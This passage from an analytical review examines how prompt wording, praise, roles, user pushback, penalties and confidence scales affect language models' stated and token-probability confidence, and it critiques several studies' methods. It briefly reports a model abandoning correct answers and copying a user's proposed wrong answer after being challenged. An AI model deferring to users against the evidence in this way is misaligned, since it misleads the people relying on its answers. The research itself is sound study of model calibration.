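| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all significantly raised confidence and lowered the correlation. Oddly, criticism made the models more confident, and irrelevant remarks raised confidence slightly more than criticism did. Much of the increase may therefore come from having any extra text in the prompt. Praise raised confidence by 0.38 points and irrelevant remarks by 0.23, which leaves only about 0.15 points for the praise itself. A test of tone needs a neutral remark of similar length as its control, because a comparison with the bare prompt mixes the effect of tone with the effect of extra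 text.

The lower correlations don't show that discrimination got worse, because they measure only whether two confidence signals agree, and both signals can be wrong about the answer. If a model copied its token probabilities into its reports, the correlation would be perfect and the reports would have the same AUROC as the token probabilities. If it then lowered its reported confidence in some of its most probable answers that were wrong, the correlation would fall but AUROC would rise. Zhang and colleagues didn't report accuracy or AUROC for the prompts with remarks, so we can't tell from their results whether discrimination changed.

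The correlation could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Reports closer to the top of the scale have less room to vary, and across the wider set of models, less varied reports tended to correlate less with token probabilities. The remarks may also have changed the token probabilities. In a separate test, removing the request for confidence from one prompt raised the average token-probability confidence of models without instruction training from 0.57 to 0.62, while accuracy stayed the same.

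The instruction to reflect token probabilities had no significant effect. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.03 for the change in correlation, so any improvement was probably small. Such an instruction can help only if the model can access its token probabilities and put them into words, and these results give no sign that the three models could.

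### Instructions to be cautious or bold

Cacioli's temperature study included an exploratory test of "liberal" and "conservative" system prompts. If these prompts worked like payoffs in experiments on people, the liberal one would lower the threshold and the conservative one would raise it, without affecting discrimination. Cacioli found no such graded shift in Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct. The conservative prompt changed the criterion, c, by only −0.01 to −0.11, while discrimination, d_a, fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

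On Cacioli's scale, a negative change in c means a lower threshold, whereas a cautious prompt should raise it. The change was also much smaller than the effect of temperature on the same two models.

Cacioli measured the token probabilities of the answers and didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the result is compatible with *SteerConf*, where a strongly cautious instruction greatly lowered stated confidence. A model can follow an instruction to state lower numbers, but it has no comparable way to follow an instruction about the probabilities of its own words. In Cacioli's analysis, c describes where those probabilities fall relative to boundaries the researcher chose, so it doesn't reflect any decision by the model about what to report.

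Refusals could have caused the loss in d_a even if caution did not harm discrimination. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, that its d-prime is 1.39 (Llama's d_a on trivia at a temperature of 1), and that it refuses the 10.6% of questions for which its evidence is weakest, the same share that Llama refused. If the analysis leaves out the refusals, AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.81, equivalent to a drop in d-prime of about 0.16, even though the evidence for every answer is unchanged.

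A loss of this size is also hard to interpret for Mistral, because regrouping the confidence scores in the main experiment changed d_a by 0.45 on average. Cacioli suggests that the conservative prompt disrupted the models' processing. That may be right, but the test can't distinguish disruption from the effects of refusals and changed answers.

### Expert and novice roles

Role prompts can change stated confidence substantially while accuracy stays about the same. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions in groups of ten. The models played an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. They answered the questions in one prompt and estimated how many of the ten they could answer correctly in another. All three models gave higher estimates as experts than as laymen.

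Xu and colleagues also assigned roles by gender, race and age. Llama and Claude underestimated their accuracy in all these roles, and did so more when playing women than when playing men. GPT-4o's estimates varied little between groups. Accuracy again changed very little, so the differences came mainly from the confidence estimates.

This looks like a threshold shift, but one estimate for ten questions can't show which answers the model doubted. Suppose the model gets seven questions right in both roles, but estimates that it got nine right as an expert and six as a layman. It may have become less sure of every answer, or it may have recognised the three wrong ones and kept its confidence in the rest. Either change could lower the estimate to six. The researchers would have needed a confidence report for each answer to calculate AUROC.

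It is also unclear whose accuracy the estimate describes. A model that plays a layman may reasonably estimate how many questions a layman would get right, but still answer them with its full knowledge. Xu and colleagues analyse the estimates as judgments about other people, following an earlier experiment in which people compared their own performance with that of others. On that reading, a low estimate is a reasonable prediction about the character and no evidence that the model has low confidence in its own answers. A researcher who wants to study the model's own confidence while it plays a role should ask for the probability that a particular answer is right.

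Roles sometimes change the answers as well. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But Gemma-2-27b did significantly worse in 22% of tasks when it played an expert in a narrow specialty, and significantly better in half as many. Irrelevant roles often lowered accuracy in all the models. Such changes in the answers can alter AUROC on their own.

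The bug-finding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues avoids both problems because reviewers in a critical role rated each finished patch individually, but its 100 tasks were too few to determine whether the role changed discrimination.

### Irrelevant details about a patient

A detail in the question can affect discrimination even if it isn't about confidence. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added a sentence about the patient's religion or sexual orientation to 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams. They chose details that shouldn't affect the answer, although they acknowledge that some may be associated with particular medical conditions.

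Nine models answered each version ten times, and the researchers measured confidence by how well the ten answers agreed, with 1 meaning all ten were identical. This measure differs from both verbalized and token-probability confidence. For three of the models, the table shows AUROC on the original questions and the change after adding each detail.

| Model | Original AUROC | Heterosexual | Homosexual | Catholic | Muslim | Atheist |
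|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.901 | −0.017 | −0.032 | −0.013 | −0.012 | −0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.860 | −0.004 | −0.022 | +0.012 | +0.011 | −0.018 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.801 | +0.037 | +0.003 | +0.028 | +0.028 | +0.027 |

OpenBioLLM's AUROC fell when the patient was homosexual, and GPT-5.1's rose when the patient was heterosexual. Both changes were statistically significant. The sentence saying the patient was homosexual also lowered OpenBioLLM's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and its average confidence by 5.5. This clearly isn't a pure threshold shift. But the model also made different errors, so the lower AUROC doesn't show that it became worse at judging any given answer. Accuracy fell by only 3.5 points when the same detail appeared in the opening description of the patient instead of in a separate sentence near the end.

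The results also depend on how confidence is measured. When Testoni and Calixto used the token probability of the chosen option, mentioning that the patient was homosexual lowered OpenBioLLM's AUROC by 0.005. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, the fall was 0.051 with token probabilities and 0.019 with agreement. OpenBioLLM therefore lost more discrimination than Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B when confidence was measured by agreement, but less when it was measured by token probability.

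GPT-5.1's higher AUROC may partly reflect the coarse confidence scale. If one of its ten answers to a question differed from the others, confidence was 0.77, and more disagreement lowered it further. Since average confidence was 0.93, the model must have given ten identical answers to at least two thirds of the original questions. Those questions all tied at the top of the scale. An extra sentence could break some of these ties by changing one or two of the ten answers to questions on which the model was already unsteady. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why AUROC barely rose when the patient was described as homosexual, even though average confidence fell slightly more than when the patient was described as heterosexual.

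### Paraphrased instructions

The effect of harmless rewording on confidence is a useful baseline for judging the effects of tone or role. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions with ten versions of the answering instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Its robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the versions. Verbalized confidence scored 0.98 or 0.99 on every question set, so it typically varied by only one or two percentage points.

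This stability does not necessarily mean that the confidence reports are good. A model that reported 95% for every answer would have a perfect robustness score and an AUROC of 0.5. The average AUROC of verbalized confidence in this study was only 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the question set. Across models and confidence measures, higher robustness tended to go with lower AUROC.

A high robustness score doesn't guarantee that discrimination stays the same either. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers wrong and reports 95% confidence in every answer. A paraphrase then leads it to report 90% for a fifth of the wrong answers. Average confidence falls by 0.3 percentage points and the robustness score stays above 0.99, but AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The study doesn't give a separate AUROC for each paraphrase, so its results show that the level of confidence was stable, but not whether discrimination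 was.

The score also leaves out any paraphrase that changed the meaning of the answer. On average, 88% of the prompts on the TriviaQA question set produced an answer equivalent to the default one, but only 64% did on PopQA. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes. If an experiment on tone or role lets the model answer again, a similar number of answers will probably change for reasons unrelated to either.

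### Pressure from a user

A user who disputes an answer can make verbalized confidence more informative and token probabilities less so. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 200 trivia questions and then sent a second message, which in one condition rejected the model's answer and proposed a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, and average verbalized confidence fell from 28% to about 10%. Tran calculated AUROC on the 195 questions for which the model gave a readable confidence report both times.

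| Confidence measure | AUROC before the challenge | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probability assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The rise for verbalized confidence is about three standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the challenge led the model to replace about 29 right answers with wrong ones, and these new errors may have been easy to detect. If the ranking of the other answers had stayed the same, and every new error had received lower confidence than every right answer, AUROC would have risen to only about 0.68. The rest of the rise could reflect better discrimination, or the model may have mainly abandoned right answers it had little confidence in, leaving right answers that were easier to separate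 from the errors.

The change in answers probably explains much of the fall for token probabilities. Qwen often copies an answer the user has just supplied, and copied words can have a high token probability even when they are wrong. But a similar calculation shows that the new errors could account for the whole fall only if they outranked almost every right answer, so some of the other rankings probably changed too.

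Other follow-up messages also lowered verbalized confidence. Asking the model to answer again, without disputing its answer, lowered it by 10 points, although accuracy fell by less than three. Confidence fell by 17 points when the user rejected the answer and proposed a wrong one, and by 15 points when the user rejected it but supplied the correct one, even though accuracy then rose to 85%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the extra turn in the conversation, much as irrelevant remarks accounted for part of the effect of praise. But Phi-4's confidence rose after all four main types of follow-up message.

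*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* avoids the problem of changed answers because its prompts differ only in where the answer appears to come from. Its main comparison uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But the researchers reported calibration error, Brier scores and average confidence for this comparison, and none of these measures discrimination on its own.

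### What each study can establish

Among the tests of tone, role and caution, only the bug-finding study provides an AUROC for each wording on the same finished answers. A stronger test of tone would use the same design with a larger sample and a neutral remark of similar length as a control. Many of the results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

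| Wording | Study | Confidence measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark | Zhang and colleagues | Verbalized | Confidence rose; cannot tell whether discrimination changed, because there is no AUROC |
| Cautious system prompt | Cacioli | Token probability | No clear threshold shift; refusals may explain the lower d_a |
| Expert or layman role | Xu and colleagues | Verbalized, one estimate per ten questions | Confidence changed; cannot tell whether discrimination did, because there are no reports on individual answers |
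| Role as a bug-finder | Kaddour and colleagues | Verbalized | Consistent with a threshold shift for GPT-5.2-Codex; possible gains for Gemini and Claude |
| Patient's identity | Testoni and Calixto | Agreement among ten answers | Discrimination changed for some models, but so did the answers |
| Paraphrased instructions | *Calibration Is Not Enough* | Verbalized | Confidence was stable; cannot tell whether discrimination was, because there is no AUROC for each paraphrase |
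| User proposes a wrong answer | Tran | Verbalized and token probability | AUROC rose for one measure and fell for the other, but the answers also changed |

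## Do stated risks and penalties move only the threshold?

Psychologists often move people's thresholds by changing the payoffs for right and wrong answers, and a prompt can describe such payoffs to a language model. Some of these prompts produce something closer to a pure threshold shift than praise or role-play does, but most of the evidence is about the threshold for answering, not for reporting confidence.

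### The best threshold

Suppose an observer has to decide whether a striped pattern tilts left or right, and stronger evidence points to the right. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, use the standard result for the threshold that earns the most on average. Measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, it is:

best threshold = [ln(P_left / P_right) + ln(V_left / V_right)] / d-prime

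For each tilt, P is its probability before the observer sees the pattern, and V is how much more a correct answer earns than a wrong one when the pattern tilts that way.

In one example, 75% of the patterns tilt left, a correct "left" earns two points, a correct "right" earns four, and mistakes earn nothing. With a d-prime of 1, the prior odds put the threshold at ln(3), or 1.10. The payoffs add ln(0.5), or −0.69, which lowers it to 0.41. At that threshold, a pattern has a one in three chance of tilting right, but a correct "right" earns twice as many points, so the two answers have equal expected payoffs.

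A stated probability of being correct should depend on the prior odds but not on the payoffs. An observer who answers "right" with evidence just above 0.41 should report about 33% confidence, because the extra reward makes the answer worth giving but no more likely to be true.

### How people respond to payoffs

Locke and colleagues tested whether people follow this norm. Ten people, including three of the researchers, judged the tilt of patterns under seven combinations of prior odds and payoffs and rated their confidence as high or low. Only the tilt judgments earned points, so nobody had a financial reason to misreport confidence.

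None of the ten people fully followed the norm, which is that confidence should depend on the prior odds and not on the payoffs. One person's confidence thresholds followed the prior odds and ignored the payoffs, but moved less than they should have. The other nine either ignored both or let both affect their confidence. Those who let both affect it were more confident in an answer because it paid more. Some may have misunderstood the instructions and reported how much they expected to earn.

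People's thresholds move too, though usually not far enough. In *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion* (2018), Frithsen, Kantner and colleagues told 206 students whether "yes" would be correct for 70% or 30% of the items in each block. The students became more reluctant to say "yes" when it was less likely to be correct. Average d-prime differed by at most 0.11 between the two conditions in the memory tests. In the visual detection tests, it was about 0.25 higher with the stricter threshold, as unequal variances would predict. So even people may only approximate a pure threshold shift.

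### Risk prompts and the threshold for an answer

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the same three two-choice tasks they had used to measure the M-ratio. One prompt described a high risk in giving the first answer, another described a high risk in giving the second, and a third didn't mention risk. Each model judged at least about 10,000 sentences under each prompt.

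On every task, GPT-5's c was below −0.6 when the first answer was risky and above 0.6 when the second was, so it needed more evidence to choose the risky answer. The other two models usually shifted in the expected direction too. Of the 27 comparisons of c between prompts, 22 showed a clear difference, three showed a significant difference that might be too small to matter, and two were not significant.

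Discrimination changed much less often. Of the 27 comparisons of d-prime, 19 showed no significant difference and four showed significant differences that may be too small to matter. With a d-prime of 2.3 and 10,000 sentences per prompt, a measured difference of about 0.15 would have been significant, so any changes in the 19 nonsignificant comparisons can only be fairly small.

The other four comparisons showed changes of 13% to 41%:

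| Model | Task | Prompts compared | Change in d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | No risk and second answer risky | 18% |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | No risk and first answer risky | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | First answer risky and second answer risky | 37% |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | First answer risky and second answer risky | 13% |

Unequal variances could explain a small change in d-prime, but not one of 41%. With a z-ROC slope of 0.8, moving c by 1.2 would change the simple d-prime by about 0.27 even if the evidence stayed the same, which is only 12% of a d-prime of 2.3. GPT-5 was the only one of the three models that reasoned before answering, so a warning about risk may have changed how it worked through the sentences. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why three of the four changes occurred in GPT-5.

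These experiments concern the threshold for the answer itself, such as "positive" or "negative". The models did not rate their confidence under the risk prompts, so we can't tell from the results whether their confidence would have followed the norm. The people in Locke and colleagues' experiment also moved their answer thresholds, but most still misplaced their confidence thresholds.

### Abstention as a threshold on confidence

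If a model may decline to answer, its decision depends on a confidence threshold. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine points.

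*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test instructions include a confidence target. For a target t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds t. An evaluator can therefore move the ideal threshold by a known amount by changing t. If answering counts as a high-confidence report, the type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers the model gives rather than withholds, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrong answers. Raising the target should lower both rates along a single ROC curve.

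*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines abstention with and without a stated threshold. The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice questions with an option to decline. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 77%.

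GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to decline. Without the option to decline, it had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it still answered about 47% of the questions it had right and 37% of those it had wrong, which corresponds to a d-prime of only 0.26. Declining more than half the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%.

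The researchers then told the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to decline if the estimate was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold as stated. When its confidence was 80%, it already declined half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. It also shifted gradually from answering to declining. Raising the threshold by another 31 points would increase the chance of declining only from 50% to 73%.

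The other three models also responded to the threshold, but to different degrees. If a model applied the threshold exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold. The actual figure ranged from 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B to 1.80 for GPT-4o. Gemma hardly reacted to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows the effect of a well-chosen prompt and can't be taken as its response to a typical one.

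The confidence scores in this analysis came from an earlier run in which the model hadn't seen any threshold. They still predicted abstention under the new instructions, which suggests that the instructions mainly changed the decision rule. A pure threshold shift would also require discrimination to be similar at every stated threshold. Token probabilities from the run with the threshold instruction can't test this, because they already reflect the decision to answer or decline.

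### Does the size of the penalty matter?

A stated penalty can have little effect when the model has to work out the threshold from it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models penalties of 0.1 to 100 points and asked them to either answer with a confidence level or abstain. The models almost never abstained, even under the largest penalties.

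Their stated confidence barely changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.69 across all penalties and 0.67 for penalties of 10 or more. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, but at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. Applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence would have raised its score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

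The wording of the option to decline can matter far more than the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

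Moon also compared decisions on individual questions. A model whose confidence doesn't depend on the threshold should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of the questions. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, they hardly followed the threshold, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the failure.

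Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

An experiment that adds a penalty and an invitation to decline at the same time can't separate their effects. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the prompt for engineering problems set the score at 1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". The researchers note that this rule also draws attention to the option of declining. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a better control when they tested 11 frontier models. Their baseline prompt already offered "I don't know", and the comparison prompts added the payoffs. According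 to Moon, the penalties only partly shifted abstention.

### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Abstention rates alone can't show whether discrimination changed, because the researcher doesn't know which withheld answers were right. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking for a best guess after each abstention. Its main prompt asked for a confidence report, set out principles such as truthfulness and humility, and offered one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Those payoffs imply a confidence threshold of 70%.

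The first four columns of this table show GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. The last two columns show d-prime and c, calculated from the rates.

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Difference | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 46.8% | 12.3% | 0.345 | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Payoffs, principles and a confidence report | 80.8% | 36.4% | 0.444 | 1.22 | −0.26 |
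| Researchers' cut-off on stated confidence | 82.2% | 34.0% | 0.482 | 1.34 | −0.26 |

The prompts in the first two rows differ mainly in their thresholds. Their d-prime values differ by only 0.14, and the guesses the model made after abstaining may not match the answers it would otherwise have given.

Zong and colleagues measure the quality of abstention by the difference between the two rates, H − F, which depends on the threshold. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and scored 0.044. A model with a d-prime of 1.22 would also score only about 0.05 if it gave 95% of its wrong answers, so a score this low doesn't show that the model discriminates poorly. Most of the rise from 0.044 to 0.444 could therefore come from a stricter threshold.

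For GPT-5 mini, a cut-off that Zong and colleagues applied worked slightly better than the model's own decisions. But across the three models they tested, their prompt scored 28.7% higher on average than the best alternative at the same abstention rate.

### Training a model to follow the target

Training can make a model adjust its threshold to the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with rewards that depended on a confidence target stated in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from 68% to 81%.

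An earlier method had used similar rewards, but the model's behavior didn't change with the target. The training algorithm compared several replies to the same question and divided their rewards by the standard deviation. If half the replies were right and half were wrong, the right ones received a value of 1 and the wrong ones −1 whatever the penalty, so the model couldn't learn from the penalty's size. He and colleagues removed this division and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. When they put the division back, the model's behavior no longer varied with the target.

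The trained model's results look much like a threshold shift. When it had to answer every question, it was right about 57% of the time. If its answers stayed the same at every target, the rounded figures imply that the share of its right answers it gave fell from 96% at the lowest target to 72% at the highest, while the share of its wrong answers it gave fell from 61% to 23%. Between those targets, d-prime falls from about 1.5 to 1.3, a difference that rounding could produce, and c rises from about −1.0 to 0.1. But the figures combine eight test sets of very different difficulty, so some of this discrimination may come from recognising hard subjects instead of individual errors.

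### Do the results carry over to verbalized confidence?

A model should abstain more when the penalty for errors rises, but it shouldn't report a lower probability of being right, because the penalty doesn't make its answer any less likely to be right. So even if penalties produced a pure threshold shift in abstention, verbalized confidence shouldn't shift in the same way.

The flat confidence reports in Wang and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this norm. But the models' decisions hardly changed either, so the models may have ignored the penalty. An experiment can show that a model is able to keep payoffs out of its confidence only if the payoffs change the model's decisions but not its confidence reports.

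Zong and colleagues' results suggest that a longer prompt about payoffs can change verbalized confidence. GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.104 with their full prompt and 0.172 with the method that used only its stated confidence. The full prompt also included requests for humility and evidence, so the payoffs may not be responsible for the difference, and calibration error doesn't measure discrimination.

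GPT-5 would be a good model to test directly, because the risk prompts clearly changed its answers. Researchers could store its answers to the sentiment task, then ask under each risk prompt for the probability that each answer is right. If GPT-5 follows the norm, its confidence in a given answer should stay the same whichever answer the prompt calls risky. If its confidence changes but AUROC doesn't, the prompt has caused a pure threshold shift in the reports, and GPT-5 has made the same error as the people who let payoffs affect their confidence.

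## Can changing the confidence question improve discrimination?

An evaluator can change the confidence question's scale, timing, or required type of reply without changing the tone or payoffs. AUROC rose after some of these changes, most clearly when models had to divide their confidence among rival answers. The evidence that a different numerical scale helps is weaker than it first appears.

### How a question can add information

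A confidence report depends on the evidence the model has when it writes the report and on how much of that evidence the report can express. Changing the question can therefore improve discrimination in two ways. It can recover information that the old report lost, such as when the model said "95%" both for answers with strong evidence and for those with weaker evidence. It can also lead the model to compute new evidence, for instance by comparing its answer with an alternative it hadn't considered.

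A finer confidence scale can improve discrimination only up to a limit. In the earlier example with a d-prime of 1, AUROC was 0.76 on a fine scale and 0.69 with two levels split at 0.5. Four levels, with boundaries at 0, 0.5 and 1, already reach 0.74. A few well-spaced levels therefore capture nearly all the available discrimination, and going from four levels to 101 would add only about 0.02. New evidence can raise the limit by increasing d-prime.

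Changing the confidence question can improve discrimination more directly if the new question shows the model its finished answer, makes it score alternative answers, or spreads its reports over more confidence levels. Praise or a request for caution gives the model nothing new to judge and no extra confidence levels, so it can help only indirectly, by changing how the model works. For example, the bug-finding prompt led reviewers to inspect the code for longer.

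### The range of the scale

Dai (2026), in *Rescaling Confidence*, tested whether the usual 0 to 100 confidence scale is a good choice. Six models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model gave its answer and a whole-number confidence rating in the same reply. Only the numbers on the scale changed between versions of the prompt, which always described the bottom as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty.

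On the 0 to 100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. The table shows each model's most common value and AUROC on that scale, followed by the reported M-ratio on three scales.

| Model | Most common report, 0–100 | AUROC, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
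| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of reports) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Every model did best on the 0 to 20 scale and significantly worse on the 60 to 100 scale. A scale of 0 to 5 also gave lower M-ratios than 0 to 100. Dai recommends 0 to 20 as an alternative to the standard scale.

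The difficulty is Dai's measure, which rescales every report to 0–1, counts those above a fixed cut-off (0.90 or 0.95) as high confidence, and subtracts z(false-alarm rate) from z(hit rate). The paper calls the result meta-d-prime, but this formula gives a type-2 d-prime, which can change with the threshold even when the evidence stays the same. The AUROCs are consistent with this reading. GPT-5.2 had a reported meta-d-prime of 1.84 and an AUROC of 0.88, but an ideal observer with a true meta-d-prime of 1.84 would have an AUROC below 0.80. Dividing by a type-1 d-prime to get an M-ratio doesn't solve the problem, because the M-ratio requires two-choice questions, while MMLU has four options and GSM8K asks for a number.

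The M-ratio fell by about 0.02 for every model when the confidence scale ran from 0 to 97 instead of 0 to 100, and Dai concludes that the number 100 is an especially strong anchor. But the cut-off between low and high confidence can make this comparison misleading, because a model that gave exactly the same numbers on both scales could get two different scores. A report of 90 becomes 0.90 on the 0 to 100 scale, which is not above the lower cut-off, and 0.93 on the 0 to 97 scale, which is. The Llama models' most common report therefore changes from low confidence to high. At the higher cut-off, the same happens to 95, the most common report from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B.

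The cut-off also affects the 60 to 100 scale, where a report of 95 becomes 0.875 and counts as low confidence. Dai found that models didn't spread their reports over the new range. The central 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned 12.4 points on the original scale and only about three on the new one. Three points still leave room for three or four whole numbers, about as many as the model mainly used before, so the narrower span needn't be a severe loss. AUROC would fall only if the model gave the same number to answers it had previously distinguished, or ranked them less well.

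The gains on the 0 to 20 scale are between 2% and 10% of the reported meta-d-prime, which is small enough for a moved threshold to explain. In the earlier example of an ideal observer, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the type-2 d-prime by 9% without any change in the evidence. Dai found the same gain for GPT-5.2 at three temperatures and under three versions of the prompt, but all these tests used the same kind of cut-off, so they can't rule out a moved threshold.

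The published averages are another reason for caution. GPT-5.2's meta-d-prime was 1.95, 1.75 and 1.68 on the three datasets, an average of about 1.79, but the summary gives 1.84. This 0.05 discrepancy is more than half the 0.08 gain attributed in the summary to the 0 to 20 scale.

Comparing the scales by AUROC would avoid the fixed cut-off, but the appendices give AUROC only for the 0 to 100 scale, and Dai leaves a full type-2 ROC analysis to future work. The study therefore doesn't establish that the 0 to 20 scale improves discrimination or that the 60 to 100 scale harms it.

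The findings about which numbers models choose don't depend on the cut-off. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's confidence reports rose from 1.48 bits on the 0 to 100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0 to 20 scale, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. The model therefore used more levels in practice on the shorter scale, although that scale offers fewer. It is still unknown whether the extra levels separate right answers from wrong ones or only add noise, but researchers could find out from the existing confidence reports.

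Offering more numbers doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) asked two older models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, to report their confidence in machine translations as a number from 0 to 1 in one format and as one of six verbal levels in another. Every numerical report was a multiple of 0.1, so the models used at most 11 values on the continuous scale.

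### Asking before or after the model solves the problem

The timing of the question determines whether the model can see its own solution. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, first asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, and told them not to solve it yet. The models then solved the problem step by step. Finally, Kale showed them the question and their answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct, without solving the problem again.

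The questions came from TriviaQA (750), a mathematics forum (500) and a set of logic puzzles (400). The table shows AUROC with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Questions | Before solving | After solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
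| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 |

Both reports concern the same answer, so the differences can't come from the model getting different questions wrong. Claude's gain in mathematics is far too large to be due to chance. The estimates it gave before solving the problems ranked them no better than guessing would, while the estimates it gave afterwards separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

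New evidence can explain this gain. Before the model starts, it can judge only how hard the problem looks. A finished solution may contain a step that doesn't follow or an answer that doesn't fit the question, and the model can use these signs without solving the problem again. It couldn't have used them in its earlier report because the solution didn't exist yet.

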